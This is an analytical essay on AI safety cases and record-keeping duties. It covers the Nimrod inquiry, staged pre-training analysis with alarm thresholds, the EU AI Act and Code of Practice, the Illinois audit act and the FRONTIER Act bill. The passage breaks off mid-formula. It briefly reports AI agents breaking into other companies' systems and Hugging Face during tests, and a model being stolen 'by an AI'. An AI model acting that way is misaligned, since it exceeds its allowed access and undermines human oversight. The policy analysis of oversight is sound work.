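The Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft had been flying for about 30 years when it got its first full safety case. On 2 September 2006 one of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined the safety case at length. The Military Aviation Authority, the British regulator, wrote its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* partly in response, and the manual goes through the Nimrod safety case's errors one by one.

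Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, run back along the fuselage and seeped into a compartment containing a very hot air duct. There is at least an even chance that no part of the aircraft had failed. The danger was in the design, and the safety case was supposed to find such dangers.

| What the safety case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had no such system |
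| Crews used the hot duct only to start the engines | They routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler | Some parts had no insulation, and elsewhere it had gaps or was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 |

The Nimrod safety case took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The final reports by the contractor, BAE Systems, left over 30% of the hazards unclassified and 40% open. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had not disclosed the scale of this to its customer. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and blamed a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for so long. People who believed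 this were only recording what they thought they already knew.

The crews and mechanics could have corrected several of these statements in an afternoon. But operators at the Nimrod's base in Scotland didn't know that the original safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE site near Manchester, gave full access to it. Auditors had missed the errors too. The Military Aviation Authority quotes a former railway inspector's complaint, from an earlier inquiry, that safety audits "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom checked whether the safety case was adequate. For an AI company, the equivalent of inspecting the aircraft would be to check that the safeguards named in the analysis are running on the servers.

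Haddon-Cave thought safety cases were themselves part of the problem, because someone who sets out to argue that an aircraft is safe will look for reasons why it is. He proposed calling them "risk cases" instead, and repeated the proposal in a speech to the nuclear industry (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. Among AI researchers, Ryan Greenblatt has similarly complained that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and he thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. A staged safety analysis avoids some of this trouble because it can conclude "we don't know yet" or "this is too dangerous to continue", although a company with a launch date will prefer a favourable conclusion.

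Nobody has good figures on how often safety cases prevent accidents. Sujan (2016), reviewing their use in several industries, reports that they are an accepted way to show disciplined risk management, but that studies have found little evidence of their effectiveness as a tool for regulators. Wilkinson, in *Review of Leveson Paper*, objects that critics dwell on the Nimrod and neglect researchers who have described the benefits. He agrees that the evidence is weak but thinks this is inevitable, because major accidents are rare and it is hard to prove that a safety case prevented one. These industries therefore offer AI developers a tested procedure and a good list of mistakes to avoid, but no measured reduction in accidents.

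### The argument for doing the same with AI

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that a safety analysis written just before public launch comes too late for some risks. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and a company can use it internally for months with wide permissions and little outside knowledge. The paper recommends that developers document the risks and intended capabilities before training, let auditors examine the system during development, and "pause and assess" if the system shows unexpected abilities.

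Plans are also easier to change before training. Before pre-training, a developer can leave a set of virology papers out of the data by changing a filter. Afterwards, it has to train the model to refuse questions about them, hope that the model keeps refusing, and perhaps train again from the beginning if it doesn't. Feakins and colleagues also include design decisions. For example, a developer might be considering an architecture that performs better but makes the model's written reasoning harder to follow. Managers can weigh that trade-off much more freely before they have paid for the training run.

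A late analysis is also likely to become an excuse for a system that doesn't quite work. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York whose warnings both British regulators reprint, called the result the "apologetic safety case", which explains why such a system is still all right. ONR's symptoms of a poor case include arguments "bolted on" after the decisions have been made.

According to Feakins and colleagues, most work on AI safety cases has taken the wrong approach. Since 2024, researchers have mainly tested finished models and treated the lack of serious problems as evidence that they are safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where engineers trust an aircraft because of the decisions they made throughout its design to reduce danger. Test flights are one part of the argument, and the absence of a crash would not be enough on its own.

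They also object to a proposal by Hilton and colleagues for separate documents, such as a "pretraining safety case", because they think this breaks up a process whose steps depend on each other. The objection seems too strong. Nuclear operators write separate reports for separate stages, and the system works because each report has to address the assumptions and unresolved issues of the last. A pre-training analysis would be useless if the team responsible for the release never read it, but so would a single long document.

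The table adapts the nuclear stages to the way companies make AI models. It shows what a developer could write at each stage, if the argument is right.

| Point in development | What the developer knows | What the analysis can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The planned data, size and computing power; results from earlier and smaller models | Hazards to watch for; a forecast of dangerous abilities, with a range; results that would stop the run; protection against theft |
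| During training | Test results from checkpoints | A comparison with the forecast; new hazards; a reasoned decision to continue, change something or stop |
| Before internal use | How a first working model behaves | Which systems and data the model may touch; who monitors it; what it could do if it misbehaved |
| Before release | The exact version, its safeguards and its test results | How customers could misuse it; how the safeguards could fail together; the remaining risk and who accepts it |
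| After a modification | What changed, and what the earlier analysis assumed | Which arguments no longer hold; which tests to repeat |

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) would add more to the first row. It proposes that developers state before training what data they will collect and combine, how they will rank the model's outputs, and what implications the resulting system could plausibly have. For the last two rows, developers already have examples to follow, including the Safety and Security Model Report that European rules call for and the risk reports that some companies publish.

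### When to do the analysis again

Reasons to revisit a safety analysis include a new training run, a new tool, a wider group of users, permission to act without approval, a serious incident, and a test result outside the forecast. Discoveries made elsewhere are also a reason. For example, after researchers found that a model can pick up traits from number sequences generated by another model, any analysis that had treated such data as harmless needed review.

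A developer shouldn't have to rewrite the whole safety analysis each time somebody edits a system prompt. Brundage and colleagues suggest a method for audit findings that works equally well for safety analyses. Each finding is recorded with its assumptions and lapses automatically when one of them stops being true. Heron's analysis would include the checkpoint used to measure its refusal rate. If the company deployed a different version, software could mark that part of the analysis as out of date within minutes, and an engineer would have to repeat the test or explain why there was no need. If the 737 MAX documents had been set up this way, software would have flagged every page that relied on the 0.6-degree figure when it changed to 2.5 degrees.

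ONR warns its inspectors about safety cases that neglect the combined effect of many modifications, each acceptable by itself. A developer that fine-tunes a model every week could pass fifty brief reviews and end the year with a model that no one has analysed as a whole. Developers therefore also need a complete review at fixed intervals, and ten years would be far too long for AI.

### Can anyone analyse a model that doesn't exist yet?

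A developer cannot work out from a list of datasets and a computing budget whether the resulting model will be able to plan a cyberattack, whereas a nuclear engineer can calculate the pressure in a vessel before anyone builds it. Kierans and colleagues favour early analysis but concede that AI differs from aviation software in this respect, because it may gain unforeseen abilities, including during development. If abilities cannot be predicted, an analysis before training is either too vague to check or invented, and no developer could honestly meet the nuclear standard for the pre-construction stage, which is to prove that the plant can be operated safely.

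The objection is decisive against any rule that requires proof of safety before training. It is much weaker against a rule that requires a forecast and a plan in case the forecast is wrong, because the developer can test checkpoints during training.

Suppose a company is about to train a large model. Its last model scored 20% on 1,000 questions about solving problems in a biology laboratory, and the company estimates from a series of smaller models that the new one will score 25% to 35%. Its experts believe that a model scoring 50% would give real help to a novice with bad intentions. In the analysis, which it dates and files before the run, the company commits to testing the model after every tenth of the training and to pausing if the score reaches an alarm level below 50%.

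How far below? The alarm has to leave room for everything that could carry the model over the line before anyone notices:

$$T - A \geq r + e + g$$

Here *T* is the danger threshold, *A* is the alarm level, *r* is the largest plausible rise between two tests, *e* is the error in the test, and *g* is the further ability that post-training might bring out. If the company expects *r* to be at most 4 percentage points, *e* at most 3 and *g* at most 5, the total is 12. An alarm at 40% would then come too late, and the company should pause at 38%. With only 100 questions, the error would be about 10 points, and the alarm would have to go off at around 31%, which is inside the range that the company expects anyway.

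Sixty percent of the way through training, the model scores 39%. The forecast was wrong, but the analysis is still useful because it requires the company to stop and choose between changing the data, tightening its security and abandoning the run. The auditor can later compare the forecast, the score and the decision, even if she has no opinion about what the model should have scored.

The method has several weaknesses. The figure for post-training is the least reliable, because a checkpoint from the middle of pre-training is not yet a usable assistant and may fail questions that it could answer after a little more training. Developers can reduce this error by briefly fine-tuning a copy of each checkpoint before testing it, though this takes more compute. An ability might also improve more than results from the smaller models suggested. Kierans and colleagues cite research suggesting that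 tests may be unable to establish an upper limit on what a model can do. The alarm also covers only the abilities that somebody thought to test. Researchers can test saved checkpoints for other abilities later, but that doesn't help a team decide now whether to continue.

A threshold also helps only if the developer is willing to act when it is crossed. Guidance from the US standards agency NIST suggests that developers have a plan to halt the development of a system that poses unacceptable risks. In 2025, Kierans and colleagues found that many leading AI companies did not appear to have one. A company that has already spent most of its training budget will be tempted to blame a bad result on flawed test questions, like the team in the pathogen example. A dated threshold doesn't prevent this, but it means the company can't move the threshold without leaving a record.

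A law could reasonably specify what the analysis must contain, when a developer must write one, and which events require the developer to revisit it. Deciding in advance which harms it must cover is much harder. Feakins and colleagues point out that one influential AI framework counts only catastrophes, which it defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A model that flatters its users into bad decisions might hurt many people without meeting that definition. They ask whether a known fault, such as training a model towards the wrong goal, becomes a hazard only when the expected damage passes the threshold, and who sets that threshold. If the developer sets it, the analysis may cover only the dangers that the developer was already willing to discuss with an auditor.

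## The duty to keep technical records in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed documentation duty now in force for general-purpose AI models. Developers of new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, while developers of older ones have until 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce the duty until August 2026.

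Most of the deadlines depend on when a model goes on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before that date. A developer must therefore have the right documents at release, but the Act rarely sets an earlier deadline for writing them.

### What the Act requires

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53* gives developers of general-purpose models four duties. They must write technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. They must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, which is the only one of these documents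 that has to be public. A developer that releases its model's parameters under an open licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

The minimum contents of the technical documentation are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Annex XI*:

- **Architecture:** the model's design, its number of parameters, and the types of input and output it handles.
- **Training process:** the methods, the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the developer optimised the model for.
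- **Data:** where the data came from, how the developer selected and filtered them, how many there were, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases.
- **Resources:** the computing power, training time and energy.

All of this is only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a small developer can write less.

Models with systemic risk are, roughly, the most advanced ones, whose abilities could cause harm on a large scale. For these, the annex also requires the developer to describe in detail how it evaluated the model, the results, any adversarial testing and fine-tuning, and how the software around the model fits together. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, separately requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from development itself. They must also record and report serious incidents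 and protect the model from theft.

To see any of this, the Commission sends a request under *Article 91*. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission may ask for the required documents and for "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, which could cover much more than the annex does. In the pathogen example, the AI Office could demand the two failed test runs from March, but only if someone there thought to ask about discarded tests and the company had kept them.

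The Commission can also amend the annex as the technology changes, without a new Act. This partly addresses the worry that a fixed list covers only risks people have already foreseen, although an amendment can't restore records that developers have already discarded.

### A form of about 3,000 words

The annex is short and general. To fill in the details, working groups led by researchers such as Yoshua Bengio wrote a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and doesn't conclusively prove compliance, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Most companies with the most advanced models have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

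Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) promise to have certain facts recorded when a model goes on the market. They can use the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which recommends a length for most written answers. It recommends 20 words for the architecture, 400 for the training process, 200 for the reasons for key design choices, and a total of 1,400 for five questions about data. A developer that followed every recommendation would write about 3,000 words, plus the figures.

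The figures may be the most useful part for an auditor. The AI Office can get the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the operations used in training and the number of chip-days, which are the facts that made it possible to check the computing power behind Olmo 3. The form's sample entries show how an official might use them. They are 7.3 × 10^10 parameters, 1.5 × 10^13 tokens and 2.4 × 10^25 operations. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training would have needed

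$$6 \times (7.3 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 6.6 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, just over a quarter of the stated total. The samples belong to separate fields and nobody meant them to match. But if a real developer sent in these numbers, the official should ask what the rest of the computing power was for. National authorities get only a range for the number of parameters and an order of magnitude for the computing power, so they couldn't do this check with any precision.

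Companies that build on the model receive even less information. The developer tells them the model's intended uses, the types of data used and how the data were cleaned, but not how the model was trained or how much computing power was used. They can ask for more if they need it to understand the model or comply with the Act, and the developer normally has 14 days to answer.

The form has two gaps that would matter in an audit. It has no field for test results, although under Article 53 the documentation should cover them. Its field for proof of the model's identity accepts a fingerprint if the developer distributes the files, but a web address if the model runs as an online service. Customers use Heron, the invented model with the doubtful refusal rate, through the company's servers. If an engineer replaced the files behind Heron's address, the address would stay the same and the form would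 still be correct.

Signatories must update the form when the facts change and keep the old versions until ten years after the model went on the market, which addresses the problem of companies overwriting their documents. The ten years don't restart with each update. If a company releases a model in 2026 and revises the form in 2034, it can discard the earlier version in 2036.

### The Model Report

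The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* requires a much longer document, the Safety and Security Model Report, for models with systemic risk. This report is the closest equivalent in current law to the nuclear industry's staged safety analysis.

The developer first writes a company-wide Framework explaining how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and estimate when a future model will reach it. It must also leave a safety margin for weak testing, for abilities that improve after the test, and for safeguards that fail. The Code names some risks that every signatory must analyse, but the company chooses the levels and must justify them to the AI Office.

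The Model Report then applies the Framework to one model. It has to contain:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding;
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether anybody outside it had a say;
- all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, how the testers got them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
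- the safeguards and their limitations, the system prompt, and any available reports by outside evaluators;
- a general description of how the company means to develop the model further over the next six months.

The requirement to list the conditions is good because it makes a developer write down the assumptions its argument depends on, which nobody did for the 0.6-degree limit on the 737 MAX. When one of the conditions occurs, the developer must update the report. If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines the justification, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. Developers must also normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, which should catch a series of small changes that each looked harmless.

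The Model Report might not have exposed the two bad runs in the pathogen example. The wording "all results" suggests that it would have, but the team believed that its questions were faulty and could have decided in good faith that the results were not relevant to understanding the risk. The AI Office can ask for more random samples from a relevant evaluation, but only if it knows the evaluation exists. The Code would work better if it required a list of every test, with the discarded ones marked and explained.

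The developer must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version with the justification. The AI Office does not have to approve the report first, so a developer can submit it and release the model on the same day. British nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can make a project wait at a hold point.

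A separate commitment, Measure 10.1, covers records that the developer keeps in case the AI Office requests them. They include detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, and the developer must keep them for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The developer must also "keep track of" its key decisions about systemic risk, but it needn't keep these records in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks. Minutes from the day of the decision would be stronger evidence than a record compiled later. The ten-year rule comes before the passage on decisions, and it isn't clear that it applies to them.

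The Code's introduction warns that information about an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a developer learns that anything went wrong, so signatories have to keep track of it in advance. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, and keep the documentation for at least five years. The same reasoning surely applies to a training run, where nobody may notice a fault for months.

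### Thin coverage before and during training

The table sorts these duties by stage. Those marked "advanced models" apply only to models with systemic risk, and most of them come from the Code.

| Stage | What the developer must record or report | What the rules leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Advanced models: notice to the Commission; a forecast of when the company's models will reach the next level of risk | A dated plan or safety analysis for this particular model |
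| Data collection | Sources, selection and filtering; a public summary | A log of what the filters removed; a duty to keep the data |
| Pre-training and post-training | Methods, main choices, computing power, time and energy. Advanced models: quick tests at chosen points | A list of checkpoints; abandoned runs; the order of events |
| Testing | Advanced models: methods, relevant results and samples | The fingerprint of the checkpoint tested; for other models, a field for results |
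| Internal use | Advanced models: a description of past use in the Model Report | Any Model Report before release |
| Release | The documentation form. Advanced models: the Model Report | Outside approval |
| Later modification | An updated form. Advanced models: an updated Model Report and incident reports | Changes that the developer judges too small to matter |

Developers of advanced models have some duties during training. They must assess risks continuously and run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points, which they can define by time, computing power or stage of development. In principle, they may continue development only if the risks are acceptable. A careful company could do everything in the biology example under these rules, but a less careful one could choose two trigger points and run a short automated test at each, since these evaluations don't have to meet the Code's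 full standards. The full assessment is due only before release, after the developer has paid for the training.

The Code covers models that a company is developing or using internally, but the Model Report is due only when the company puts the model on the market. That may happen long after staff start using the model, or never.

The European rules are mixed evidence for the first premise, that rule-makers can specify the important facts in advance. They show that a regulator can write a usable list. But a developer could comply with all of it and still delete every checkpoint, dataset and raw answer, apart from the samples in its Model Report, the day after release. An auditor with a new question would then have only the developer's descriptions to search.

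### Stricter records for high-risk systems, but later

The AI Act has a second set of documentation rules, for AI systems in sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery, among other examples. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation* says the company must write the documentation before the system goes on the market, in a form that lets authorities assess whether the system complies.

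The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists records that are closer to what an auditor needs. They include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the person responsible. The company has to explain the trade-offs it made, describe its risk management system and record relevant changes throughout the AI system's life. It also has to document changes it plans in advance, similar to the change control plans the FDA accepts for medical devices. A company that built a recruitment tool on Heron would need signed test reports for the tool, but Heron's developer would have no such duty for the underlying model.

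The duty that requires the better records, the one for high-risk systems, doesn't apply yet. The EU amended the Act with a law known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The high-risk rules had been due to start six days later. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products such as medical devices.

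### The first requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. Developers with systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

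Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that figure refers to questions about copyright. The AI Office sent the safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, didn't name them, and said that the Commission had left out some companies with which it was already in close contact.

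According to Virkkunen, the Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model and how much access they give outside evaluators. It also asked what they do with safety recommendations from outside and how they monitor a model after release. These are sensible questions after a summer in which AI models broke into other companies' systems during tests, but none of the questions Virkkunen described was about the training record.

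Little public evidence shows how hard the companies found it to answer, partly because the answers are confidential. Some had already failed at the easier task of publishing an adequate summary of their training data. Euractiv had reported that many developers' summaries were sketchy or missing, and the Commission wrote to those that had not published one or had ignored informal questions about copyright. OpenAI says it does publish such summaries, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Lawyers at WSGR Data Advisor (2026) advise developers to check that their documents are complete, up to date and consistent with each other, and to set up a procedure for answering formal requests.

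A company that ignores a request will get a second one, and then risks a fine. The maximum fine for breaking the rules themselves is 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can also test a model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to the parameters, the source code and the servers, up to the level that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't see what the testers are doing. This access would be enough to catch the swap of Heron's files. The regulation doesn't mention old checkpoints or training logs, so the AI Office would probably still have to send a request for information to get them, and rely on the developer having kept them.

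The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its powers if these fail, partly because of staffing. It was still recruiting when enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. It has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and a panel of 60 independent experts, but the panel only advises. The AI Act doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to hire an outside auditor to check their records, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act requires outside audits of the largest online platforms. For now, the AI Office's staff may be the only people outside a company who read its documents critically.

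### Too much paperwork, or too little of it in public

Companies complain that the Act is a burden, and the European Commission has partly accepted this. When it proposed the Omnibus, the Commission said that consultations, including one with a panel of smaller firms, had revealed problems serious enough to endanger key provisions. The delay for high-risk systems followed. Smaller companies may also document those systems on a simplified form, and the Code lets them put less detail in a Model Report.

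The complaint is weak when applied to the basic documentation form. A company that has trained a general-purpose model should be able to write 3,000 words about it, and if it can't find the figures, the form isn't the cause. The Model Report takes much more work. The company has to assess each risk, describe every relevant evaluation and revise the text as the model changes, and a company with several advanced models may have to do this all year round. That work is worth doing only if the analysis affects what the company builds.

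Civil-society critics complain, by contrast, that the documents stay secret. The Code only encourages developers to publish what is in the form. They must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive material. There are decent reasons for some of this secrecy. A full account of how a model's protections against biological weapons work would help people trying to defeat them, and engineers may write more frankly if competitors won't read the result. But these reasons hardly apply to how many tests a company ran or when it ran them.

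The Code gives outsiders one form of access. After release, signatories must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. A university team could therefore measure Heron's refusal rate and publish a result of 91%. But it would have no right to see test EV-88, so it couldn't tell whether the company had measured a different model or had never measured anything.

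## The duty to be audited in the United States

American lawmakers have started with audits. Illinois will make the largest developers hire an outside auditor every year, but tells them very little about which records to keep. The European rules tell developers what to write down and leave the checking to officials.

The first state laws on frontier models did not require audits. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out their own rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it because they have much of the technical expertise. The law also gives government bodies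 the power to verify what companies claim. It is also meant to produce evidence for later laws, because nobody yet knows which rules work.

New York followed with a similar law, the RAISE Act. Neither state makes a developer hire an outside auditor, so verification depends on what officials can find out for themselves. The company in the pathogen example could publish a sensible framework and a tidy system card, and the two bad test runs would probably remain secret unless an employee reported them. Ziosi thinks California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

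### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Public Act 104-0538, requires some AI companies to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with Section 10 of the act. The requirement covers the companies to which the act applies in full, which are those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. It takes effect for each company on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company first meets that description.

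This audit is broad because Section 10 contains most of the company's duties. The company must publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it sets its danger thresholds and how it reviews risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. With each new or substantially modified model, the company must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

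Section 10 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. To check compliance, an auditor has to compare the company's published statements with its testers' findings, which requires the test records.

The act protects the auditor's independence in fairly standard ways. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make her fee depend on the result. The company must give her access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. The clause doesn't mention staff or computer systems, so it is unclear whether she could insist on interviewing, for example, an engineer who threw out two test runs.

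The company may also forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, and may require her to read everything on its premises. These restrictions help keep the model's safeguards secret, but if she can't take a log away, she will have to compare fingerprints on the company's machines, probably with the company's software.

Her report must contain:

- whether the company substantially complied, and any material deviations, with the reasons for them and her recommendations;
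- a detailed assessment of its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest;
- her methods and the nature of the information she reviewed, with the lead auditor's signature.

The description of what the auditor reviewed may be the most useful item, because it shows readers whether she examined test logs or only policies. Within 30 days of getting the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe and justify its redactions. The attorney general and the emergency management agency have a right only to the redacted version.

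### What a company in Illinois has to keep

The act has two retention rules. The company must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years. It must also keep whatever it redacts from a published document for five years. The act does not require a developer to create or keep a training log, a checkpoint, a dataset or the raw answers from a test.

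Suppose the events of the pathogen example happen in 2028. The company runs its three tests in March and releases the model in April. Its software deletes test logs after 180 days, so the logs of the two bad runs are gone by the end of September. When the auditor asks for the pathogen tests in January 2029, the company hasn't broken either retention rule, but it gives her the only test it still has, which is clean.

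The rule on redactions makes this result rather odd. If the company had described the bad runs in its transparency report and then blacked out the description, it would have had to keep the unredacted text until 2033. Because it never mentioned the runs, it was free to delete everything.

The penalties have a similar gap. A company can be liable for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one if it skips the audit, makes a false statement, fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own framework. The list doesn't include losing a record the company should have kept or refusing the auditor a file. However, the attorney general, the only person who can sue, could argue that an audit without access isn't the audit the act requires.

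Record-keeping can be made enforceable in one indirect way. If a company promises in its framework to log every test for dangerous abilities and keep the results for five years, the state can penalise it for breaking that promise. But the act doesn't require companies to make such a promise, and their lawyers may well advise against it.

### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would introduce two layers of outside checking. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, with five cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

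A developer is "large" if, over the past 36 months, it had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. This definition would cover a heavily funded company that sells very little, which the Illinois revenue test would miss. Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. Much of the wording is the same as in Illinois, including the rule for keeping the report, but the auditor would also get access to records, staff and systems.

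A "very large" developer has revenues above $5 billion and development spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. Besides the yearly audit, it would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would assess the company continuously and report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether the planned fixes are enough.

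If the verifier decides that new information has invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it must report this within seven days. Brundage and colleagues' lapsing audit findings would work in much the same way. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

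| | Illinois act | Federal bill, large developers | Federal bill, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company comply with Section 10? | Did it follow its own framework? | Is the remaining catastrophic risk acceptable? |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| What the company must keep | Audit report; redacted information | Audit report; redacted information | Also each assessment report and the "materials supporting" it |
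| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The duty to keep supporting materials for at least five years after each assessment is the closest either text comes to requiring a developer to preserve evidence. But a company could delete the records of a test it never showed the verifier, because they don't support any report. The duty also starts only once there is an assessment to support, which might be long after training.

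The bill also leaves the record-keeping duty out of its list of violations that carry a fine. This may be a drafting mistake in which someone cited the wrong letter, because the list includes the subsection just before it, which lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports and which a developer could hardly violate. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order a company to keep its records, but the order wouldn't recover logs the company had already deleted.

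The Under Secretary could fill part of the gap when issuing minimum requirements for frameworks and for assessments, which would be due within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The bill lists subjects that the rules for frameworks must cover "at a minimum", which seems to leave room for a duty to log tests and decisions. A company that ignored such a rule would fail its yearly audit.

The bill could also end the Illinois audit before it starts. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois act as the laws this clause targets. A state might still be able to make developers keep records that they don't have to show anyone, since that isn't obviously disclosure, auditing or incident reporting, but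 a developer would probably challenge such a requirement in court.

Congress has moved slowly on the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee session on the bill and for new language on containing AI systems, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI backed parts of the bill in mid-September, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Two days later, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act had still not become law in early December.

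### Following the rules and being safe enough

The bill has two layers. A compliance audit determines whether the developer did what it promised in its framework, and an adequacy audit, which the bill calls an assessment, determines whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose the company behind Heron, the invented model, promises in its framework not to release a model that refuses fewer than 90% of harmful requests. The released version refuses 91%, so it passes a compliance audit on this point, but it still answers about 450 harmful requests a month. An adequacy auditor has to find out what those answers would help people do, and may conclude that the 90% threshold was too low. Conversely, a company that forgets a minor sign-off has broken its framework, even if the risk is negligible.

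Compliance is much easier to audit. The auditor has a text to check against, two competent auditors should usually agree, and neither has to decide how much danger the public should tolerate. But the company writes the text, and in Illinois it can be fined for breaking its own framework, so it has a reason to promise as little as possible. A promise only to "consider test results before release," for example, is very hard to break. Specific federal minimum requirements would help.

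An Illinois auditor has to look beyond the framework in one respect, because her audit also covers false statements. In the pathogen example, she would have to check whether the system card misled its readers. A federal compliance auditor would only have to check whether the company had followed its own testing rules.

For adequacy, the bill does supply a standard. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. In the simplest terms, the model passes if

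$$B > p \times H$$

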